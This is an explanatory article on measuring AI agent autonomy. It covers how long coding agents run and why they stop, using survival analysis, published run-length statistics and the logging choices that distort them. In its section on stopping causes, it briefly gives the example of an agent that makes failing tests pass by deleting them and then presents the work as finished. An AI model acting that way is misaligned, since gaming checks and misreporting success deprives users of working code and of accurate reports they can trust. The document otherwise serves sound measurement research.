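# Measuring AI agent autonomy from how long agents run and why they stop

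## Agent runs, their endings and the idea of autonomy

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly using tools, such as a web search or a command line, until it stops. Agent developers and researchers often report how long an agent works before it stops, and they tend to interpret longer runs as a sign of greater autonomy. An uninterrupted run does show how long the agent worked without help, but agents stop for very different reasons. An agent may finish the task, hit an error, or be stopped by a person who has lost patience. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, has methods for durations that can end in more than one way.

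### Sessions, runs and steps

The word "agent" has never had one agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. After crowdsourcing 211 other definitions, Willison adopted this one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal matters for measurement because, as Willison points out, it gives the loop a stopping condition.

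The model cannot run anything by itself. It writes a request to use a tool, and a surrounding program, which Anthropic calls the harness, executes the request and returns the result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The harness also applies the permission rules, so it helps determine when an agent stops.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* follows an agent through the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. The model then reads the file and its tests, edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. With no more tools to call, it writes a short message saying the bug is fixed, and the loop ends.

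Each pass through the loop is a step, which consists of one call to the model and any tool calls that result. The request above took four steps. A run is all the work from the developer's message to the closing message. The developer might then review the change, go to lunch and send another request. That request starts a second run, with the history of the first still in the agent's context. A session consists of the runs and the waits between them.

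*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex, shows that coding logs divide naturally into these three levels. A run took about nine model calls and eleven tool calls on average, but the median run had only two tool calls, so a minority of very busy runs raises the average. Waits for a person made up 92% of all session time, which makes the run a better unit than the session for studying the agent.

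The sources use other words for a run. Zhu and colleagues call it a request. Anthropic's researchers call it a turn when they write about autonomy, but the company's documentation uses "turn" for a single step, so the auth.ts run is one turn in the first sense and four in the second. A run can also involve more than one instruction. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a user can add input to a Codex run in progress without starting a new one, so a long run may include a good deal of human direction that can't be measured by its length.

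### Five ways to stop, and runs that have not stopped yet

The auth.ts run ended in a completion, which means the agent ended the run and presented the work as finished. A run can end in a completion even if the work is bad, for example if the agent made the tests pass by deleting them.

A human interruption occurs when a person stops the agent partway through a run, as when a developer notices that it is editing the wrong file. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of real use of its products, used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by their likely reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, people had received enough help to continue by themselves, so an interruption doesn't always mean that something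 went wrong.

A clarification stop occurs when the agent halts to ask the user for a decision, information or permission. For example, it might see two reasonable ways to repair the login code and ask which one the developer prefers. Anthropic found that offering a choice between approaches was the most common reason Claude stopped itself, at 35%, while requests for missing passwords or other access accounted for 12%. Clarification stops can be hard to tell apart from completions because a Codex run always ends with a message to the user, which may be an answer or a follow-up question, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains.

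Some runs end in failure because something breaks, such as when the connection to the model drops while the agent is still reading the test file. Others end in a limit stop, when the run reaches a preset cap on time, steps or spending. With a cap of two tool-using steps, the auth.ts run would have stopped after the agent saw the problem but just before it made the edit to fix it.

Some runs fall outside these five stopping causes because they were still going when the researchers collected the data, so they have no recorded ending. Analysts have to decide how to count them. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*, which presents the TraceLab data, closes every request still open at the end of the log and counts its time with the others. This doesn't distort the measurement if the agent had already answered and the user never wrote back. If the agent was still working, the request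 is recorded as shorter than it really was.

### What autonomy means

Anthropic's researchers use "autonomy" for the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, and they acknowledge that this usage is informal. They treat autonomy as a feature of a deployment, created jointly by the model, the user and the product. All three affect how long a run lasts. A model that asks when it is unsure will stop sooner than one that guesses. A user who approves every action by hand interrupts the agent more often than one who lets it proceed and watches.

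Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a Claude Code command that lets the user define in advance what counts as done. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the user's condition is met and, if not, sends the agent back to work, until it meets the goal or uses up a set number of tries. The same model with the same request can therefore run much longer because of a product feature.

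Lassiter and Bent instead describe autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from a definition common in robotics, the ability to operate without a human operator "for a protracted period of time". That definition includes time, which may be one reason duration seems a natural measure of autonomy. But Feng and colleagues drop time when they adapt the definition to software, and define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They grade it by the role left to the user, from an operator who makes the plans to an observer who can only watch and hit an emergency switch. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy on this scale. The test they propose measures how little help an agent needs to reach a given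 success rate, and does not measure time.

The disagreement is partly about whether autonomy lies in an agent's ability, its permissions or its conduct, and it is unclear which of these run length measures. It might represent what the agent could do without intervention or limits, what people allow it to do through their settings and patience, or what it did on one occasion. For example, an agent might be able to work usefully for three hours, but its user caps it at thirty minutes and the bug it is given takes four minutes to fix. The logged run length will be four minutes. That figure is correct as a record of what happened but far too low as an estimate of the agent's ability or the user's permission, and timing the run more carefully would not correct this.

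Run length is a rough measure even of an agent's conduct. Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy for autonomy and points out that a more capable model may do the same work faster, which would shorten its runs without making it less independent. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent at the other extreme, with very long runs, that processes sums all day in the background without supervision and has only a calculator as a tool. They count this as high autonomy because no user is involved. Anthropic's researchers would probably rate it lower, since they associate high autonomy with an agent making its own decisions about what to do.

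### Survival curves, hazards and censoring

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study the time from diagnosis to death, and engineers use it to study the time from a machine's installation to its breakdown. The method needs a starting point and an event. For an agent, the starting point is the human input that starts a run, and the event is the run stopping for any reason. "Survival" then means only that the run is still going. Short survival does not imply failure, since a run may succeed within a minute.

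Five invented runs are enough to show the main ideas.

| Run | Minutes observed | How the run ended | Runs still going just before | S(t) just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | completion | 5 | 0.80 |
| B | 3 | human interruption | 4 | 0.60 |
| C | 5 | clarification stop | 3 | 0.40 |
| D | 6 | still going when the data end | 2 | 0.40 |
| E | 10 | completion | 1 | 0.00 |

The survival curve, S(t), gives the probability that a run is still going after t minutes. It starts at 1 and steps down whenever a run stops. When run A stops, four of the five runs remain, so the curve falls to 4/5 = 0.80. When B stops, three of the remaining four continue, so the curve falls to 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60. At minute 5 it falls to 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40.

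Run D needs different treatment. All anyone knows is that it lasted more than six minutes, and statisticians call such an observation censored. Run D belongs among the runs still going for as long as somebody was observing it, and after minute 6 it leaves the calculation without pulling the curve down. The tempting shortcuts both go wrong in the same direction. An analyst who pretends that D stopped at minute 6 gets a curve of 0.20 from that point on. One who throws D out is left with four runs, of which only E outlasts minute 5, and gets 0.25 where the proper figure is 0.40. Either way the agent's runs look shorter than they were. (The fall to zero at minute 10 rests on run E alone, so it is no evidence that runs never last longer than that.)

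The hazard at a given moment is the rate at which the runs still in progress are stopping. At minute 3, one of the four runs still in progress stopped, a proportion of 1/4. At minute 5, one of three stopped, so the proportion rose to 1/3. With more data, an analyst divides such proportions by the length of the interval to get a rate. A hazard of 0.1 per minute means that about one in ten of the runs still in progress will stop within the next minute. Because the hazard describes only the runs that have lasted this long, while the survival curve sums up everything since the start, the hazard is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone for another five minutes.

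In the table, the curve first drops below one half at minute 5, so the median run length is five minutes. So far, neither the curve nor the median takes account of why a run stopped. A second agent could have the same five durations, but with a user who had to interrupt runs A, B, C and E because the agent was doing damage. Its survival curve and median would be the same, yet few people would call the two agents equally autonomous.

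Sorting the stops by cause helps, but it does not show what each run would have done otherwise. Run B stopped at minute 3 because a person intervened. Without the intervention, it might have finished at minute 4, asked a question at minute 7, or repeated the same steps until it reached a spending limit. The log records only the ending that came first, a problem statisticians call competing risks. The reasons that Anthropic collected suggest that people do not interrupt at random, which makes the problem worse. Someone who stops an agent because it is hanging may well have cut short a run that would have continued for a long time, while someone who already has enough help may have stopped one that was nearly done.

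## What published figures on run length show

Most published figures on run length group runs together regardless of why they ended. The best known come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. Anthropic timed each Claude Code run from when Claude started working until it stopped, whether Claude had finished the task, asked a question or been interrupted by the user. It could time whole runs because Claude Code is its own product. It cannot reliably do this for agents that outside customers build on its models, because it receives their activity as separate requests. The duration figures therefore cover only interactive use of one coding tool.

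### A stable median and a longer tail

The median run lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

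On a survival curve, the 99.9th percentile is the time at which S(t) reaches 0.001. The curve for Claude Code hardly moved over most of its height, but the end of its tail extended to longer times. In a batch of 100,000 runs, the headline 99.9th-percentile figure depends on the longest 100. A typical user could have used the product throughout those months without noticing any change.

Anthropic's researchers nevertheless consider the longest runs more revealing than the median, because they think those runs show the most ambitious uses of the product and where autonomy is heading. They would expect the median to stay stable in a fast-growing product, because new users are inexperienced and less willing to let the agent work on its own. A company can also measure duration directly on every run, without judging what the agent was working on.

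The researchers acknowledge that the measure has weaknesses besides the greater speed of more capable models. Harder tasks lengthen runs, while subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task at the same time) shorten them. The same model can also run at different speeds. Anthropic offers a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute run spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes in that mode, though the agent would do the same work, still without human help. The researchers say they measured the combined effect of users' patience, task difficulty and the product's efficiency, and could not separate the three.

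The study also reports, separately from the durations, why Claude stops to consult the user. Besides offering a choice of approaches and asking for missing access, Claude stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Requests for access and approval together make up 23% of these stops. A user could prevent many of these requests, and so lengthen the runs, by changing the agent's settings.

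Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and questions increased faster with complexity than interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Hard tasks therefore affect run length in both directions, since they need more work but also give the agent more reasons to stop early.

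### SWE-chat finds fewer questions than interruptions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from researchers at Stanford University, allows a partial check of Anthropic's figures. It contains coding sessions from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire.io that saves their conversations with agents alongside the code. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and the researchers used only those when they compared durations and stopping rates with Anthropic's.

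The median run lasted about 20 seconds, the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. As in Anthropic's figures, most runs end almost at once and a very few last most of an hour. The gap between this median and Anthropic's 45 seconds is harder to interpret, because the users, months and model versions all differ, and the two groups may have defined the start and end of a run differently.

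Some other durations in the paper are hard to reconcile with these. Runs that began with a request to write code averaged 6.3 minutes, and runs about understanding or testing code averaged 3.5 minutes. If nine runs in ten take less than a minute and a half, the remaining tenth must average more than 21 minutes to bring the overall average to 3.5. The averages leave out several kinds of request and may include agents other than Claude Code, which could account for part of the discrepancy. Either way, an average is a poor summary of these data because a few very long runs can multiply it several times over.

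In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of runs, and users interrupted 4.5%. Anthropic had found more questions than interruptions. The two studies are closer on interruptions, which Anthropic found in 5% to 9% of runs depending on the user's experience, so they probably differ mostly in the rate of questions. Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find so few questions in SWE-chat. The way questions were counted may explain much of the difference. Their example of a clarification stop is a call to Claude Code's dedicated question tool, so they may have missed questions that Claude asked in an ordinary closing message.

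How often agents asked questions also varied with the kind of work. They asked questions in 6.8% of the runs about writing code, compared with 2.7% of those about understanding or testing it. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude asks more on complex tasks. It also means that two groups of users could see different question rates from the same agent because they do different work.

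SWE-chat also omits some of the runs that went badly enough for the user to give up, because the tool never publishes the log if a developer abandons the agent's output entirely. The 4.5% figure for interruptions may therefore be too low even for these developers. They are also unusual among programmers, since they adopted a new tool early and work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

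### Later figures, and claims of runs lasting hours

Two companies have published run lengths from other groups of users. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers Claude Code use at companies whose software teams Jellyfish monitors. The median run lasted one minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. The formula adds a minute to every run, so one minute is the lowest possible value and the median is less informative than it looks. Zed's *Agent Metrics* gives weekly figures from users of the Zed code editor who agree to share data. The median run for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was around 50 seconds in March 2026.

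| Source | Runs covered | Median | Upper percentiles | Stopping causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, October 2025 to January 2026 | about 45 seconds | 99.9th: from under 25 to over 45 minutes | questions and interruptions, separately from length |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, open-source developers, January to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 90th: under 1.5 minutes; 99.9th: 55 minutes | questions and interruptions, separately from length |
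| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code in companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 99th: 27 minutes; 99.9th: 94 minutes | none |
| Zed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Zed editor, March 2026 | 47 to 55 seconds | 90th: from 294 to 425 seconds | none |

None of the four breaks run length down by why the run stopped, so a reader cannot tell whether the longest runs were completed, interrupted or ended some other way. In Jellyfish's data, a user interrupting the agent looks the same as a user giving it more context. Jellyfish's researchers looked at a few of the longest runs. One agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another was checking on something every ten minutes without producing any output. Ranking runs by length would put both among the most autonomous in the data.

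Other recent reports have moved away from timing single runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and counts the actions Claude takes per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was around ten, and some prompts led to more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. These counts are a more reliable measure than minutes because a faster model would not lower them, though an agent repeating steps without making progress would still raise them. The report also rates whether sessions succeeded, but it does not cover why runs stopped.

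OpenAI's figures measure tasks by how long a model estimates they would take a person, not by how long Codex runs. Codex might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of users in May 2026 gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to works agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) adds that 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours.

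Buteau reports in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* that the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, and that the 99th percentile was 71 hours in a day. The 71 hours are a total across parallel runs, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock or more agents working for part of the day. Three very long runs could produce the same total as several hundred short ones, so the figure doesn't show how long individual runs lasted.

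Claims of single runs lasting many hours come mostly from companies promoting their own products. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a series of customer stories, Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to leave running overnight. OpenAI made a similar claim for Codex in March 2026, in a post quoted in Rhodes's *OpenAI Codex usage data shows developers delegating complex tasks*. Such accounts are decent evidence that overnight runs happen, but not of how often they happen or how many fail, because the seller chose the examples.

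The Rakuten story in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* is more informative because it describes the way long runs used to go wrong. If an earlier model made a mistaken assumption in the first step of a job meant to last five hours or a full day, and nobody checked in, the agent could spend much of its time repairing the damage or never reach the goal.

### Does a smooth rise show that models could do more?

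Anthropic's researchers conclude from their figures that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The 99.9th percentile of run length rose steadily across model releases, whereas the researchers would expect it to jump with each release if autonomy depended only on what models can do. This suggests to them that trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all contributed.

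Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile run in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

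The comparison with METR's estimate is weak evidence for an overhang of unused ability, and Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a person would need. An agent that does a five-hour job in 42 minutes has a 42-minute run and may have no unused ability. The same objection applies to Baumann and colleagues' comparison of their own 55 minutes with a later METR estimate of 12 hours. The staff figures are better evidence that something improved, but a better model would also succeed more often and need less help, so they are consistent with either an overhang or none.

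The smoothness of the rise is a reasonable argument against new models lengthening everyone's runs on the day they come out. But users switch gradually, which can turn a sudden improvement into a slow rise. Suppose that one run in a thousand lasts over 25 minutes with an old model, and three in a thousand with its successor. The overall figure is 1.4 in a thousand when a fifth of all runs use the new model, 2 when half do, and 3 when all do. If the switch takes two months, the share of runs over 25 minutes rises smoothly for two months, even though the only cause is a better model. Anthropic's chart also shows a seven-day rolling average, which would blur a sharp jump a little further.

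Later data look less smooth. According to Latent Space's newsletter issue *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, the 99.9th percentile recovered from its dip when Opus 4.6 came out. Jellyfish separated the runs by model and found that the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 held at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Releases seem to affect the longest runs, but a lasting gain in ability would not explain why the spike faded. Perhaps people saved their biggest jobs for the new model. Some of the spike could also be noise, because a daily 99.9th percentile rests on very few runs when few people have tried the model.

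Run length can also rise without a new model or any increase in trust. In Zed's figures, the 90th-percentile run length for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 44% in three weeks, from 294 to 425 seconds, although the model had not changed. Zed could not tell whether the cause was server load, the way the model handles longer conversations or something else. If slower servers were the cause, users waited longer but the agent did not become more independent.

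The work also changed during Anthropic's study period. In the company's follow-up, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated market value of the average session rose by 27%. Larger jobs, and jobs that involve waiting for other programs, could gradually lengthen the longest runs, and so could new features. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a goal mode in Codex, generally available since 21 May 2026, that turns a single run into a persistent loop.

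Companies with full logs could separate these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Possible cause of the rise | What the logs should then show |
|---|---|
| Users moving to a better model | little change within each model, and a jump when each user switches |
| Growing trust | longer runs month by month for the same users, with the same model and similar tasks |
| Larger or different tasks | little change once analysts compare similar tasks |
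| New product features | a jump when users get the feature, whichever model they use |
| Slower servers or longer waits for tools | more minutes per run, but no more actions |

Even clear evidence that trust is growing would not quite establish an overhang, because that claim is about whether agents would have done good work if people had left them alone for longer. A company could test this more directly by keeping the model fixed, randomly letting some users' agents proceed with fewer approvals or higher limits, and comparing the number of accepted completions on similar tasks. If the agents with more freedom completed more work that users kept, the model had been capable of more than people allowed. If corrections and failures increased instead, the users' caution was probably justified.

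## When the clock starts and stops, and how endings are recorded

To time a run, an analyst has to decide when the clock starts, when it stops and whether it pauses while a person is thinking. Researchers make these choices differently, often because their logs limit their options, and the differences can change a study's findings.

### Most session time is waiting

Zhu and colleagues timed both sessions and runs in their TraceLab data.

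| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 5.1 minutes | 8.2 hours | 5.9 hours | 206.5 hours |
| Run | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |

The mean session is almost a hundred times as long as the median one, because some developers leave a session open for days and then come back to it. Waiting for people took up 92.3% of all session time, although the median session was a single run and so had no waits between runs. When Zhu and colleagues capped each wait at one hour, the waiting share fell to 64.3% and the mean session to 1.8 hours. Mean session length therefore depends heavily on how long people leave sessions open and on the cutoff the analyst picks.

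SyFI TraceLab, the project's website, covers a later and larger set of logs. The median wait in these logs was about 86 seconds, but roughly 90% of all waiting time came from waits of more than an hour. The researchers also had to change their definition of a wait because the old one missed some idle time in Codex logs, and a reader could have mistaken that omission for a real difference between Codex and Claude Code.

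Studies of commercial services found similar patterns on a larger scale. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examined how long servers should keep a model's stored context for sessions in Microsoft's workplace products. In the Deep Research agent, gaps between runs made up 7.0% of the gaps between model calls but 92.6% of the idle time. The similarity to Zhu and colleagues' 92.3% is a coincidence, since their figure is a share of all session time.

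Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, analysed 35,037 coding sessions from a single day and found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime working. The idle time they measured includes mid-run pauses, such as waits for a person to approve an action, so it isn't directly comparable either. Measuring run length requires distinguishing an agent that is waiting from one that has finished, which they argue the software running these agents should also do.

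In Zhu and colleagues' data, tools took up 59.8% of run time and the model 41.0%. (The shares sum to slightly more than 100%, presumably because a tool can start while the model is still writing.) Calls lasting over a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time, and the median run had only 0.3 seconds of tool time. One or two slow programs may therefore account for most of the length of a very long run.

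### How logs distort run length

The SyFI Trace Atlas starts the clock at the user's message and stops it at the model's last output before the next request. This works well for runs that end with a closing message, but it tends to make interrupted runs look shorter than they were. For example, if a developer stops the agent ten minutes into a slow test, the model's last output was the command that started the test, so the recorded time leaves out those ten minutes.

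Time spent waiting for a user's answer can make runs look longer. A question in Claude Code's closing message ends the run, but when Claude uses its question tool, the answer comes back as a tool result and the same run continues. Zhu and colleagues time these questions as tool calls and note that they can take minutes. If an agent works for four minutes, asks a question through the tool, waits fifty minutes for an answer and then works for three more, the log shows a single run of 57 minutes, even though the agent never worked for more than four minutes without help.

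Waits like this could explain a good part of the longest runs. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 30 of every thousand runs. According to SyFI TraceLab, 3.6% of waits in Claude Code sessions last more than an hour. If people took as long to answer a question as they take to send their next message, about one run in a thousand would contain a wait of over an hour. That alone would put the 99.9th percentile at around an hour, close to the 55 minutes in SWE-chat. People probably answer questions faster than they send their next message, so the real effect is likely smaller.

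Permission prompts can make closely supervised runs look longer. For most tool calls, Codex logs give both the total time and the time the tool was running. Zhu and colleagues found that the two differed by 78 hours out of 418. The median gap was 0.13 seconds, but the 99th percentile was ten seconds. They suspect that the longest gaps come from people or automatic checks approving commands, though starting up programs also takes time. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for the most experienced users. If the clock keeps running during permission prompts, this growth in trust would make runs look shorter.

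A message that arrives mid-run can steer the agent without stopping it. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the agent receives such a message with the next tool result and continues working. Jellyfish Research, part of a software vendor, collects customer data showing whether the agent or the user was active in each minute. It counts a run as ending just before the next minute with user activity, so a mid-run message looks like an interruption. If a developer adds "use the test database" halfway through an hour of work, this rule splits one 60-minute run into two of about 30 minutes, although the agent never stopped.

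This also affects Jellyfish's findings on supervision. The person was active for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest runs, but in only 9% of the runs below the 90th percentile. Jellyfish presents this as low supervision of long runs, but it is partly because the same amount of activity is a smaller share of a longer run. For example, one minute of typing is half of a two-minute run but about 1% of a 94-minute run.

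Some messages logged as the user's come from software. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied about 250,000 sessions from Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent people use mostly for messages, scheduling and other everyday tasks. People wrote 74.8% of the inputs in Claude Code but only 30.8% of those in OpenClaw. The rest included automatic reminders, instructions for particular skills and "heartbeats", which are scheduled messages that prompt the agent to check whether anything needs doing.

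An analyst who starts a new run at every input would get a false difference between the two products.

| Average per session | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of all kinds | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Inputs written by people | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Agent responses | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Responses per input | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Responses per input written by a person | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Claude Code seems to do more than twice as much work per run when every input counts as the start of a run, but the difference disappears when only messages written by people count. Neither method is quite right. The first starts a new run when a reminder arrives in the middle of a task, which it should not do. The second attributes work started by a heartbeat to the person's last request, when that work belongs in a separate group.

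METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and warned that when one agent starts another, the first agent's instructions can look as if a person typed them. A check of 100 messages classed as human, all from the most advanced user, found no clear mistakes, but the error rate could still be up to about 3%.

Agents also spend much of their time waiting for other programs. Codex moves slow commands into the background and uses a separate tool to check on them or send them input. Calls to this tool took up three quarters of the Codex tool time that Zhu and colleagues could break down. For some of that time, the background program is doing useful work, such as running tests, but the agent may be doing nothing. The three-hour run that Jellyfish found waiting for a build is an extreme case.

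Subagents make runs harder to time and count. If three subagents work in parallel for twenty minutes, the run lasts about twenty minutes but contains an hour of agent work. Their logs may also look like three extra runs, with the main agent recorded as the user who started them. According to Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code used at least one subagent in 48% of sessions, so analysts can't treat this as rare. METR reports main agents separately from the total that includes subagents. Analysts could do the same for run length by timing the main run once and reporting the subagents' total working time next to it.

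### Why studies disagree about questions

The way studies count questions also helps to explain why Baumann and colleagues found fewer questions than interruptions, while Anthropic found more.

SWE-chat contains 8,601 calls to the question tool and about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 calls per 100 prompts. This is close to the 3% of runs in which Baumann and colleagues report a clarification stop, which suggests they counted only questions asked through the tool. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 "completed turns". "Completed" seems to mean only that Claude ended the run itself, so a question in a closing message could count. One common reason was that Claude needed diagnostic information or test results, which it could easily request in an ordinary message asking the user to run the program and paste in the error.

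In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent writes a plan and asks the user to approve it before changing any code. In SWE-chat, submitting a plan was the last tool call in 14.7% of interrupted runs but made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues count these runs as interrupted, but the agent had already stopped to ask for permission, so it makes more sense to classify them as clarification stops in which the user said no.

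Relabelling them would lower the interruption rate from 4.5% to about 3.8% of runs. If every submitted plan counts as a clarification stop, including those users approved, the 2,966 plans and 8,601 question calls come to about five per 100 prompts. Agents would then consult users more often than users interrupt them, as Anthropic found. This calculation is rough because it mixes different agents and a run can contain several calls. Still, changing the labelling rule may be enough to reverse which rate is higher, even if the agents behave the same.

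### Minutes, steps, tokens and human time

An analyst can measure the length of a run in several ways. In an invented 60-minute run, the model works for 20 minutes, tools run for 30 and the user takes 10 to approve a command. The split between model and tools matches the average in Zhu and colleagues' data. At the speeds they report, 20 minutes of model time produces about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over roughly 100 steps. If the user switches to the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 20 minutes become 8.

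| Measure | Normal mode | Fast mode | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 60 minutes | 48 minutes | whether anything was working |
| Active time | 50 minutes | 38 minutes | how fast the model and tools were |
| Steps | about 100 | about 100 | how much work each step involved |
| Output tokens | about 56,000 | about 56,000 | work done by tools |
| Time a person would need | 3 hours | 3 hours | how the agent worked and how much help it had |

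A model that is 2.5 times as fast shortens this run by only a fifth, because the tools and the user take just as long. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect when comparing two models in a research agent. One generated text 2.43 times as fast as the other, but using it for most of the work cut the total time only from 14 hours to 10. Speed can also change without any choice by the user. In another of their tests, processing four requests at a time instead of one made the model about four times slower on each request.

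Active time excludes lunch breaks and slow approvals, so it is a better basis than clock time for comparing agents. But it still includes time the agent spends only watching a build, or on housekeeping such as summarising its own context when a session gets too long. Summarising took an average of 156 seconds in Chang and colleagues' data.

Step and token counts don't depend on speed, but an agent that checks a build every minute adds steps without making progress, and a wordy model uses more tokens for the same work. The model also rereads its context at every step, so Zhu and colleagues' data had nearly 300 times as many input tokens as output tokens. A total that includes input mostly measures how often the model reread the same material.

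The time a person would need describes the size of the task, as in METR's time-horizon estimates, and usually comes from someone's judgement. METR had a model estimate these times from its staff's transcripts. On average, the model's estimates fell within a factor of two to three of human estimates, and most were too high, so a task estimated at three hours could easily take a person one. The comparison covered only 34 human estimates.

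The best measure of run length depends partly on why the run stopped. Clock time is the natural scale for studying interruptions, because people lose patience according to how long they have waited. Steps are better for studying step caps, because a 100-step cap stops every run that reaches it at the same step, but after widely varying numbers of minutes. For general comparisons, active time is a reasonable default if the analyst also reports steps.

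### Giving every run exactly one ending

A run should start when the agent begins acting on a message that a person wrote. It should end when no model call, tool or subagent is working on it any more. The analyst then picks one of the five stopping causes. If the log leaves two open, the one higher on this list applies:

1. human interruption
2. limit stop
3. failure, including a log that breaks off without explanation and an agent that gives up without asking for anything
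4. clarification stop
5. completion

A run that was still going when the data ended is censored and gets no ending.

Under this rule, a question ends the run whether the agent asks it through a tool or in a closing message. A question in a closing message counts as a clarification stop if the requested work is unfinished, as in "Which database should I use?", and as a completion if the work is finished, as in "The bug is fixed. Shall I update the documentation too?" A message that steers the agent without halting it does not end the run, but the analyst should record it because it is still human direction.

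Permission prompts are the most awkward case. They meet the definition of a clarification stop, so a developer who approves every command would split one long run into dozens of short ones. These short runs fairly reflect how little the agent does without a person, but they are hard to compare with published figures. If analysts tag permission prompts separately, they can also rejoin the short runs and report the results both ways.

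Whether the user accepted the work needs a separate label, because it usually becomes clear only from the next message. In SWE-chat, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a fault in about 46% of prompts, so users did not accept many of the completions. Baumann and colleagues used a model to make these judgements, and in a test on 100 examples it agreed with the human verdict 79% of the time on whether the user was pushing back at all.

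Labelling errors distort the measured rates of rare endings most. Suppose agent A ends 6% of its runs with a clarification stop and agent B only 1%. A labelling model catches 80% of the real clarification stops and wrongly flags 2% of all other runs. For A it reports 0.80 × 6% + 0.02 × 94%, or about 6.7%. For B it reports 0.80 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.8%. A's true rate is six times B's, but its measured rate is less than two and a half times B's. Most of the B runs labelled as clarification stops actually ended some other way, so any typical length calculated from them would be largely meaningless.

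If people check a random sample by hand, they can estimate both error rates and correct the shares:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For B, this gives (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 1%. The correction recovers the overall share but does not identify which labels are wrong.

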